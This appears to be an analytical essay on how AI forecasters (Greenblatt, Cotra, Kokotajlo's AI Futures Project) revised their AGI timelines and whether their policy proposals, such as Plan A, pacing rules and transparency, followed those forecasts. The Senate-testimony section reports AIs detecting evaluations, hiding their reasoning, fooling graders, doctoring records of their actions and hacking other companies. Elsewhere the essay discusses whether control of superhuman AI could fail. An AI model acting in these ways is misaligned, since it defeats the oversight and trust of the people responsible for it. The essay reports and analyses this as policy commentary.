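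4. From there to the full automation of research engineering would probably take more than a year, with a median of about two years.
5. Automating the rest of AI research might take another three to eighteen months.

Greenblatt differed from Kokotajlo on how likely the horizon trend was to bend upwards enough to double the average pace before AIs could do month-long tasks. He put the chance at 10% or 15%, and Kokotajlo's figure at about 35%.

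By April 2026 part of that disagreement had shrunk. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt wrote that horizons did seem to be bending upwards, somewhat earlier than he had expected, on software tasks where an AI can easily check its own work. On these tasks the AI writes a set of tests and keeps improving its program against them, so an early mistake rarely ruins the project. He had expected the 50% horizon on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but now thought it was about twenty times as long.

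He had tried this himself. On two software projects that would each take people 3 to 30 years of labour, AIs did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor. On a hard AI research task, they made a few days to a little over a week of progress, mainly because they were bad at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. His estimate didn't rise further because most AI research at companies is more like the research task than the software projects.

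Greenblatt now put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at about 26%, or 30% on a slightly weaker definition. This was almost the same as his estimate at the start of 2025, but with fifteen months less to go. Like Kokotajlo, he had moved his forecast later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. Their forecasts are not independent, though, since Kokotajlo had moved his median after talking to Greenblatt.

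Greenblatt also warns in his post against reading too much into the gaps between medians. His median for the point at which AI researchers matter more than human ones was early 2031, and his median for TED-AI was about three and a half years later. Yet he expected the step between them to take only about 1.75 years if the earlier milestone arrived before 2035. Suppose each of two steps is equally likely to take one, two or nine years, independently of the other. The median for each step is two years, but the median for both together is ten, because it is more likely than not that at least one step takes nine. Subtracting the first step's median from the median for both would suggest that the second step takes eight years. The same caution applies to the gaps between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for the Automated Coder and AGI.

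His policy views have a simpler history. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranked four plans by how much political will each would need, and Marsh later borrowed them. Plan A allowed about ten years for safety work, Plan B one to three years and Plan C two to nine months. Under Plan D, a small team inside a company would work with little computing power or support.

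None of these depends on a particular date for AGI. In July 2026 Greenblatt co-wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which again proposed a delay of about a decade. The probability he gave to automation by the end of 2028 had nearly doubled since the previous year, but the delay he favoured had barely changed in length. A scenario with six authors doesn't show exactly what each of them wanted, but this one kept the idea he contributed in 2025 almost unchanged.

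### Cotra's milestones and her policy advice

Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, told 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that AI would probably surpass the best human experts at every remote task in the early 2030s. She said she had been one of the few people on a conference panel the year before who did not expect AI to do everything humans can by 2030.

On 14 January 2026 she published forecasts for that year. According to a machine-written summary of her Planned Obsolescence post, she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated during 2026 and a 5% chance of AI that dominates top experts. By 5 March she was writing in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

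Her longer forecasts are harder to follow because she changed the milestones. If AGI is only a few years away, she argued in another Planned Obsolescence post that spring, changing the definition can double or triple the median number of years to it. She proposed three thresholds for any field of work:

- **Adequacy:** machines can just about keep going with no people at all. Farming has never reached this, because tractors do nothing if nobody drives or programs them.
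- **Parity:** losing the machines would slow the field down more than losing the people would.
- **Supremacy:** removing the people would speed the field up. Chess has reached this stage, since a human partner only gets in a computer's way.

Parity in coding is close to what Kokotajlo's group calls the Automated Coder. For AI research as a whole, Cotra expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. Greenblatt wrote in April that her median for research parity was early 2030, about a year before his own. These forecasts are compatible with what she said in October, so although she revised her near-term software forecasts, it isn't clear that she changed her date for AGI.

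According to Wilbin's summary, Cotra called in the October interview for better early warning systems, transparency requirements for AI companies and a plan to direct AI labour towards the problems AI creates. For early warning, she wanted to check benchmark results against evidence of how much AI speeds up real software and research work, as METR had begun to do. Cotra is also very probably the METR employee who wrote a post supporting Plan A's transparency rule in the summer of 2026, since it appeared on the blog where she publishes. If so, she came to favour much more openness after working on a risk report that companies could redact. The post's argument rested on that experience, not on an earlier date for AGI.

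In the interview, she said that people who fear AI tend to think it will by default transform society within perhaps five years or even a week, and want to stretch that to about ten years. Moderate enthusiasts for faster AI often think the same change will take 50 or 100 years, and want to cut red tape to bring it down to 35. The two groups give opposite advice because they expect different speeds of change once powerful AI exists. This helps explain why forecasters can change their dates without changing their policies, since someone whose median for AGI moves by three years but who still expects an explosive takeoff has little reason to switch sides.

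### What the AI 2027 authors shared with their critics

People who disagree about both the date and the speed provide a stronger test of whether advice depends on forecasts. In July 2025 Kapoor and Larsen attended a two-day workshop where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and found hardly any. Kapoor and Narayanan still thought it was hard to find a "middle ground" with AI 2027, and afterwards explained why in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini drafted a joint statement, which he and his co-authors rewrote until they were satisfied. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

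Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave medians of 2030, 2035 and 2033 for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything humans can do at least as well as top humans. Kapoor and Narayanan did not expect it any time soon, and thought that people would still outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least fifty years. All five nevertheless endorsed these policies:

- Fund research on aligning AIs, and also develop ways to control AIs that work even if alignment fails.
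- Do not give today's AIs autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres, companies or government decisions.
- Require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures and explain in detail why they believe their systems are safe.
- Have independent auditors evaluate AIs during training as well as at the end.
- Strengthen protection for whistleblowers, and give outside safety researchers a legal safe harbour.
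- Build expertise inside governments to test models and to coordinate defences that AI companies cannot provide.
- Help useful AI products spread through the economy.
- Watch for a secret intelligence explosion, and get information about capabilities, safety techniques and incidents out to the public quickly.

The list is more specific than a general call for transparency, but it does not include a treaty, chip tracking or a limit on training, even if AI starts to automate its own development. The five asked governments to "be on the lookout" for secret self-improvement but did not say what should happen if they found it. The agreement includes none of the measures that later made Plan A controversial.

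The remaining disagreements show why.

| Question | Authors of AI 2027 | Authors of AI as Normal Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Where would strong AGI come from? | Current systems, with progress accelerating once AI automates AI research | A long feedback loop with the real world, which limits the pace |
| What do high benchmark scores show? | Some are important evidence of how close automation is | They say little about whether an AI can do the job |
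| Would control without alignment be enough? | For weaker AIs, but it would probably fail for superhuman ones | Other controls would help to manage the effects of AI |
| What happens when AI improves AI? | Probably an intelligence explosion | Bottlenecks such as a lack of real-world data may hold it back |

If control is enough, a government can treat a dangerous AI much like other hazardous technology, and the measures on the shared list might be sufficient. If control fails as AIs become superhuman, someone has to solve alignment first, and delay becomes valuable. The two sides disagree about how AI behaves at a certain level of ability, so they would still disagree even if they accepted the same date.

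Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged, in a passage quoted in a footnote, that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AIs achieved recursive self-improvement. A commenter asked what evidence over the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The joint text doesn't answer that, though its authors said they were working on ways to measure which future was arriving.

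### Preparing a slowdown without starting one

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, tried to write policy for people who could not settle that argument. It was responding to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that more than 1,300 AI company employees had signed by then. Kokotajlo's group answered the letter the same month.

IFP assessed three claims in the letter. It thought there was empirical support for the claim that companies were approaching the full automation of AI research, and cited a simple METR model in which AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. It found much thinner evidence that automation would be dangerous, or that slowing it would be a good response. For example, Anthropic's own tests suggested that its recent models had sped up progress, but independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no speed-up as of August.

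IFP therefore defined pacing as a conditional policy. Officials would first identify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set thresholds. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving customers, making AI safer or strengthening society's defences. In October, Cotra had similarly suggested redirecting AI labour. Under such a policy, AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

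Until then, IFP wanted governments to take only measures that met five criteria:

1. They target only AI development that could do serious and irreversible harm.
2. They slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, or speed it up.
3. They cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks never arrive.
4. They do not put cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage.
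5. They do not create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

The third criterion makes the package suitable for people with different forecasts. One of its 23 measures would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI systems, at least $84 million a year. Others would fund cybersecurity and defences against pandemics, which would be useful even without AGI. IFP also wanted the government, industry and philanthropists to develop technology for verifying an international agreement, including a data centre built so that outsiders could check everything it did. Like Turner and Kokotajlo, IFP thought that two governments that wanted a reliable deal today would lack some of the tools they needed.

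IFP gave several reasons for not starting a slowdown now. Slowing AI could delay economic growth and new medicines, and it was not yet clear that automation would create dangers serious enough to justify those delays. A rule that bound only American companies might also help their Chinese competitors. But IFP thought that waiting without preparing was risky too, because a frightened public might then demand crude measures. It compared the proposed guidelines to planning for the "day after" an explosion in capabilities, and thought the planning would be more useful than following the plan strictly. Thresholds might also help the two camps compromise, since someone who doubts that AI will ever reach a dangerous level gives up little by agreeing to rules that apply only at that level.

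IFP proposed milder transparency rules than Plan A. It asked companies to publish much more about how AI progress works and how far they had automated their research, but opposed making this compulsory. It thought the leading American and Chinese companies already knew most industry-wide technical findings, so publishing them would change little. Companies would have to disclose only information about risks, such as incident reports and the documents describing how a model should behave. IFP pointed out that neither California's nor New York's AI safety law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident in which its AIs hacked other companies.

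Some of the 23 measures are less robust than others. IFP recommended stronger export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment because a longer American lead would give the government more time and leverage. But the value of chip controls depends on how long they have to take effect, as Marsh had pointed out, and IFP was trying to avoid assumptions of that kind. The controls may also make China less willing to cooperate on verification, which IFP wanted the two governments to develop together.

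The main gap is in the thresholds, which IFP left the federal testing body to draft with advice from companies and outside experts. IFP also asked how long policymakers would have to act if progress stayed exponential, but did not answer. In the most worrying case it described, jumps as large as the one from Claude Mythos could come every week or even every day. Crossing a threshold would then have to trigger action that officials had already authorised and practised, because they would have no time to debate it afterwards.

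## Did the revisions follow stated principles, or were they ad hoc?

Kokotajlo's group changed its advice for several reasons. Its proposals became more demanding while its AGI dates were moving later, so the dates were not the reason at that stage. At least one change came from a flaw the group found by writing a scenario, as its own method recommends. Others came from arguments about politics, and the group gave no reason for two. The forecast clearly changed the advice only in November 2026, when the group called for slowing down at once. It had already published the rule connecting its forecast to its advice.

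### Did policy follow the dates?

If the group had matched its policy proposals to its forecast dates, the proposals would have softened until January 2026, when the median dates for AGI were latest, and hardened from April, when those dates began moving earlier.

The policy proposals did not soften as Kokotajlo's forecast moved later. In April 2025 he asked AI companies for much more openness than he had asked for six months earlier. By October his median forecast had moved from 2028 to about the end of 2029, yet the draft of the group's next scenario had the United States and China pause AI development before either had a superhuman coder. In December Marsh proposed a registry of powerful AI chips, and most of the group's staff tentatively agreed with him.

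The months after April 2026 fit better, since Plan A came out soon after the medians moved earlier. But work on Plan A began while the medians were still moving later. In mid-2025 the AI Futures Project promised that its next project would contain detailed recommendations for governments and AGI companies, and Plan A then took about a year. The release date is no guide either, because the group first delayed the launch and then brought it forward, according to Astral Codex Ten.

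In August the group moved its forecast for the Automated Coder slightly earlier. That same month it dropped total research transparency from its domestic plan, the opposite of what one would expect if forecast dates drove its policy.

The people who signed Plan A also disagreed about the dates. In April 2026 their medians for AGI included roughly mid-2029 (Kokotajlo), mid-2033 (Lifland) and mid-2034 (Greenblatt), but all three signed a plan with a deal in 2029 and a delay to 2040. In a Lawfare podcast recorded on 3 August, Kokotajlo said the scenario has superintelligence arriving in 2030 if nobody intervenes because the group was unsure of the real date and wanted its scenarios to have different ones. It had already written one about 2027.

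The group might still have recommended different policies if its beliefs about AGI had been very different. Lifland's median in 2021 was 2060, and someone with that forecast has little reason to want a treaty in 2029. Kapoor and Narayanan, who don't expect strong AGI soon, endorsed a list of policies that didn't include a treaty. The group's medians moved by a few years, but all the authors already thought preparation was urgent across that range, so the changes had little effect on their proposals.

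The AI Futures Project gave one possible reason in January 2026, when it wrote that takeoff was at least as important to forecast as the arrival of AGI, though it got far less attention. If AI goes from automating research to superintelligence in about a year, a government can't build an inspection system after takeoff starts, whether that is in 2028 or 2034.

### Did policy follow the scenarios?

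If the group consistently followed its method of scenario scrutiny, each policy change should trace back to a written story in which the earlier policy failed.

The best-documented case is the crash programme for verification technology, which the group added in 2025 after noticing that its draft treaty depended on equipment that didn't exist. The group also changed its near-term advice.

AI 2027 itself is a less complete case. Lifland told AXRP that the group tried for a while to write a slowdown ending that would still go well if two or three months were too short to solve alignment. They couldn't write one that seemed realistic, because the necessary geopolitical assumptions were so hard to make, and they published the version in which people get lucky. Plan A looks like a response to that failure, since it allows years instead of months, but this is an inference.

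Mutually assured compute destruction, the scheme for wrecking new data centres if the treaty collapses, also comes from working through a story. In it, the deal breaks down over something like Taiwan after a couple of years of building. Kokotajlo guessed that ten times as much computing power would make AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much would make it ten times as fast. A takeoff that would have lasted a year would then last about four months with ten times the computing power, and about five weeks with a hundred times. Kokotajlo didn't say when the group noticed this danger, but it is easy to miss in a one-page proposal.

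Kokotajlo later regretted putting the treaty before any serious American regulation, a problem the method did not reveal. In the scenario, only modest reforms such as an AI transparency act in 2027 come before the treaty. He came to think China would be more likely to agree if the United States already had a good version of the rules at home.

Kokotajlo connected this with Richard Ngo's criticism that the group, by writing so much about a race with China, reinforced the idea that there was a race to win. If everyone is likely to lose control of the AIs, it isn't much like other races. Kokotajlo said that the group had wanted to start from policymakers' existing views, and that Ngo might be right. The group had not noticed the gap in a year of drafting the scenario, until an outside critic pointed it out.

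In the group's defence, a detailed scenario gives critics something specific to attack. The day after the launch, in the AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, Larsen admitted to "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy. He asked for research on whether Plan A was feasible and desirable.

Kokotajlo wanted a harsher test than writing. On Lawfare he described one of the war games Japanese officers played before the Battle of Midway in 1942. The officer playing the Americans had a fleet waiting to the north and wrecked the Japanese force. The planners dismissed the result because they believed the Americans didn't know they were coming. The Americans did know, and won the battle in much the same way. He hoped officials in Washington would come to treat superintelligence with the seriousness routine in military planning.

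In the group's own war games, the American and Chinese players usually agreed to unplug their data centres only after a superintelligence had gone rogue. In Plan A, the two countries agree years before anyone builds one. The group can reply that the scenario describes what governments should do, but its games suggest that the timing of the deal is the least realistic part, and the group didn't change the plan to reflect that.

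The main changes in the group's advice come to about nine, although someone else might divide them differently. Their origins are as follows:

- **A flaw in a story:** the verification programme, and probably compute destruction.
- **Reasoning about how rivals and leaders would behave:** spreading AI among many companies, publishing research under a treaty, and publishing less of it without one.
- **Politics:** putting American rules before the treaty.
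- **The forecast:** starting to slow down immediately.
- **No stated reason:** the share of computing power that companies could spend on AI research, and the shift in November from preferring Plan A over Plan S to apparently welcoming either.

This count is too favorable to the group in one respect. The group argued at length for publishing training methods, but it never explained why it no longer wanted companies to keep trade secrets, as it had only a year earlier.

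The computing figures are the clearest example of an ad hoc revision. In late July 2026, the policy wish list in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* suggested that companies use 80% of their computing power for customers and 20% for research. The group's example a week later left 5% for making AIs more capable. Kokotajlo suggested 10% in September, and Larsen and Dean modelled a cap of 15% in November. The categories differ a little, since the July figure apparently included safety research and the later ones did not, and each figure was only an illustration. But anyone drafting a bill would have found four figures in four months, with no explanation of why one was better than another.

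### Did policy follow the news?

Some of the group's smaller proposals were reactions to events. It asked companies to publish their system prompts after Grok started talking about "white genocide", and it reviewed the European Code of Practice when the code was in the news. Plan A doesn't fit this pattern, because the group had spent a year on it and released it before the news that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face.

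The August proposals look much more like a reaction to events. The AI Futures Project post *How to pace the US frontier*, by Lifland, Halstead, Dean, Larsen and Miles Kodama, opens by citing the open letter that AI company employees had published the week before.

The letter explains the proposal's timing better than its content. Its signatories asked the American government to support an international effort, and the five writers responded with rules that the United States could adopt alone. Kokotajlo, a member of the group but not one of the five, had already argued for regulating at home first in the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded on 27 and 28 July.

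Because it rushed, the group for some months recommended rules that it had tested less thoroughly than it asked others to test theirs.

Later work by others gave the domestic route some of the support it lacked. ChinaTalk compared Chinese companies to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. They learn from American models, copy proven American methods, and pick up ideas from blog posts and parties in San Francisco. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies have less to learn from. Giving up computing power also slows progress less than it seems to, because each step up in ability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If each step takes ten times as much, a company that halves its computing power falls behind by only about three-tenths of a step. ChinaTalk concluded that the United States could probably slow down without losing its lead, which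 strengthens the case for acting without a treaty.

Events had a more direct effect on Kokotajlo's estimate of what governments would do. Kevin Frazier, the host of the Lawfare podcast, said that after the Hugging Face incident Kokotajlo had raised the chance of Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered the chance of Plan D, in which companies race at nearly full speed, from 30% to 20%. Kokotajlo didn't dispute the figures. He was also encouraged by the employees' letter. He said the companies had more or less been planning to follow Plan D until recently, but then OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed the letter.

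Plan D lost ten percentage points, but Plan A gained only three. The other seven must have gone to the remaining possibilities, including American regulation without a treaty. This matches the change in his advice over the same weeks.

A forecaster should revise a political forecast when the politics change, and Kokotajlo could do so without changing his estimates of how well each plan would work. But the forecast also affected his recommendation, since he put domestic rules first partly because he thought they were easier to get.

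### What did Kokotajlo ask the Senate for?

On 30 September 2026 Kokotajlo testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing called "Rogue AI", which dealt largely with the Hugging Face attack. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that the chairman, Josh Hawley, had invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who declined.

In a five-minute talk, Kokotajlo told the senators that his team thought AI companies could automate AI research "any year now", and he put the chance at about 50% by the end of 2028. He said that about a thousand AIs had taken part in the attack, and that companies that automated their research would run groups hundreds of times larger. People would then be like the board of directors of a company whose staff were all AIs, and would depend on the AIs to explain what was going on.

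He gave three reasons why people would find it harder to notice when an AI was pursuing its own goals:

- AIs increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so their behaviour in tests will soon reveal almost nothing about how they will behave elsewhere.
- Researchers have been able to follow an AI's thinking by reading its written reasoning, and this is becoming less reliable.
- AIs are becoming better than people at hacking, and some have already tried to fool grading systems and doctor records of what they did.

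He then asked for far more transparency, complaining that METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI, with six days on site. He also asked for the cut in computing power for AI research to about 10%, which would free chips for customers and safety work. As a test, he said that if companies were really pacing themselves, the trend lines of progress towards automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI would bend downwards.

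The request for transparency dates back to 2024, and the one about computing power was only two months old. Kokotajlo's talk mentioned neither China nor 2040. The omission may only reflect his audience, since a subcommittee on disaster management is an odd place to ask for a treaty. But according to Liu, the senators were split over whether slowing AI would give China the lead. Kokotajlo gave those who worried about China no reason to change their minds, although the group had published one in August.

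Hawley mainly wanted to make developers pay for damage their AIs cause. According to a reader of Kokotajlo's blog who watched the whole two-hour hearing, Kokotajlo called such liability necessary but not enough, because the companies had too much money to gain by being first and penalties would arrive long after the harm. He and Turner had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier, when they tried liability out on the story of Agent-4. If the reader's account is right, Kokotajlo held to that conclusion in front of a powerful ally who wanted a different answer.

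Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next, though several senators supported more public reporting of AI incidents. Five days after the hearing, Kokotajlo asked the New York City Council for the same two things, openness and a slower pace, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026).

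### Which recommendations lasted?

The table compares the earliest version of each recommendation with the latest.

| Recommendation | First form | Latest form | Verdict | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness about AIs used inside companies | Companies announce major new capabilities (October 2024) | Much more disclosure, with fuller outside investigation of incidents (September 2026) | Strengthened | METR could investigate only one of OpenAI's incidents |
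| Protection for whistleblowers | Legal cover for reporting lawbreaking or extreme risks (October 2024) | On the wish list (July 2026) | Kept | No change to explain |
| Publishing training methods | Companies keep them secret (October 2024) | Public under a treaty; without one, companies publish only required safety research (August 2026) | Strengthened, then softened | Chinese rivals would get American algorithms and give nothing back |
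| Safety cases | Public, with no approval needed (October 2024) | Assessors use them to estimate risk, possibly under a legal cap (August 2026) | Strengthened | A cap rewards companies that make their AIs safer |
| Slowing down | Only "if necessary for safety" (mid-2025) | Companies start as soon as possible (November 2026) | Strengthened | Automated AI research looks likely in 2027 |
| Less computing power for AI research | 20% of the total (July 2026) | 15%, for capabilities work only (November 2026) | Kept, with changing figures | None for the figures |
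| Agreement with China | Inspectors and chip checks enforce a deal (mid-2025) | A detailed plan that follows American rules (August 2026) | Strengthened, but now second in order | Domestic rules are easier to pass and may help persuade China |
| Verification research | A crash programme (October 2025) | Equipment that limits data centres to running existing models (August 2026) | Kept | A draft scenario failed without it |
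| Preventing a seizure of power | Monitors log leaders' queries to AIs (mid-2025) | Several companies in several countries have equal AIs, once there is a treaty (July 2026) | Strengthened, then postponed | A project far ahead could destroy its rivals |

The group dropped nothing on this list outright. In August 2026 it retreated on publishing training methods and on spreading control of AI, because the United States would be acting without China. It could restore both if China joined, so the retreats look more like consequences of the new order than changes of principle.

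### Did the title outlive the forecast?

Critics could fairly ask why the group kept its alarming title and agenda after pushing its dates back by several years. Marcus and several newspapers treated the later dates as an admission that the scenario had failed.

The AI Futures Project replied that it had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. It said that it believed in April 2025, and still believed in January 2026, that AGI and superintelligence might arrive soon, so people should prepare, and that nobody could confidently predict the year they would arrive.

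This reply is accurate, and it answers the charge that the group had changed its story. It is a weaker defence of the title, which gives one year and no probabilities. The AI Futures Project added its clarifying note to the foreword more than seven months after publication, when millions of people had presumably already formed an impression. The group also kept the date after Kokotajlo's median moved later, partly because of the work needed to change it. Lifland told AXRP that moving the scenario's events to 2028 or 2029 would have been "a pretty large amount of work", so the group made few changes.

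Readers still treat the group's odds as certainties, even when they know its work well. In the notes to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a podcast of 27 November, the host writes that Kokotajlo "of course, expects superintelligence next year". In the episode, Kokotajlo said that full automation of AI research was "slightly more likely than not in 2027" and might come in 2028 or 2029. A title with a year in it makes this mistake easier, though no title could prevent it entirely.

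The April 2026 forecast carried the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", and by November the group's dates were back near 2027. That later shift doesn't justify keeping the title in January, when Kokotajlo's median was December 2030 and nobody knew the dates would move back. A better point in the group's favour is that outsiders can check its record. On Lawfare, Kokotajlo said that his views had "wobbled back and forth" and directed Frazier to a public chart of every median he had given. Aschenbrenner, whose 2027 date was just as striking, has published nothing comparable.

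The group's policy proposals are easier to defend than the title *AI 2027*, because they never relied on the 2027 date. But they rest on the belief that AGI "might be built soon", which is so broad that none of the group's revisions could have contradicted it. It is consistent with a median of either 2028 or 2035. That belief is enough to justify cheap preparation such as verification research. It is weaker support for Plan A, which would restrict a whole industry for a decade, and the group has said little about what evidence would lead it to propose weaker measures.

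A broadly sympathetic Astral Codex Ten reader wanted Plan A to describe what should change if AI's self-improvement stalls or slows down. The summary of the July interview covers the opposite case, in which governments can extend the pause indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment. Two of the August options, the nine-month rule and the cap on risk, partly meet the reader's objection.

### When does the date matter?

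The forecast date for fully automating AI research affects when to begin slowing down, a question that divided the group's members in August 2026. If the United States can slow down for only about a year, it has to guess which year to use. Suppose a slowdown does the most good just before companies fully automate AI research. If there is a 55% chance that they will do so in 2027, a slowdown that begins that January is probably well timed, but if the chance is 10%, it is probably too early.

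The November call for an immediate slowdown applied the condition the group had set in August, that the Automated Coder should be very near. Of all the group's revisions, this one follows most directly from a rule it had already published. It also depends most on the forecast being right, and the group had put that forecast together in a hurry.

In the November podcast with Patel, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Erdil doubted that better AIs could keep improving themselves for long with a fixed supply of computing power and data. His median for full automation was 2040, and he thought it was too early to pause.

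The two agreed on more than Patel had expected. Both thought even the lower probability was high enough that the world needed a realistic plan, and both wanted the United States to stop antagonising China if it might need a treaty later. Their forecasts differed by thirty points, which led them to disagree about whether to pause now, but about little else that a government would have to decide.

Erdil's case against pausing may not rest only on dates. Patel subtitled the episode "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake", a line that appears to be Erdil's. If so, he also worried that a slowdown would lack public support until people had seen more of what AI can do. In his answer to the Senate two months earlier, Kokotajlo had said that people might not notice the danger until it was too late. Neither argument depends on a particular year, but an earlier date leaves less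 time to persuade the public.
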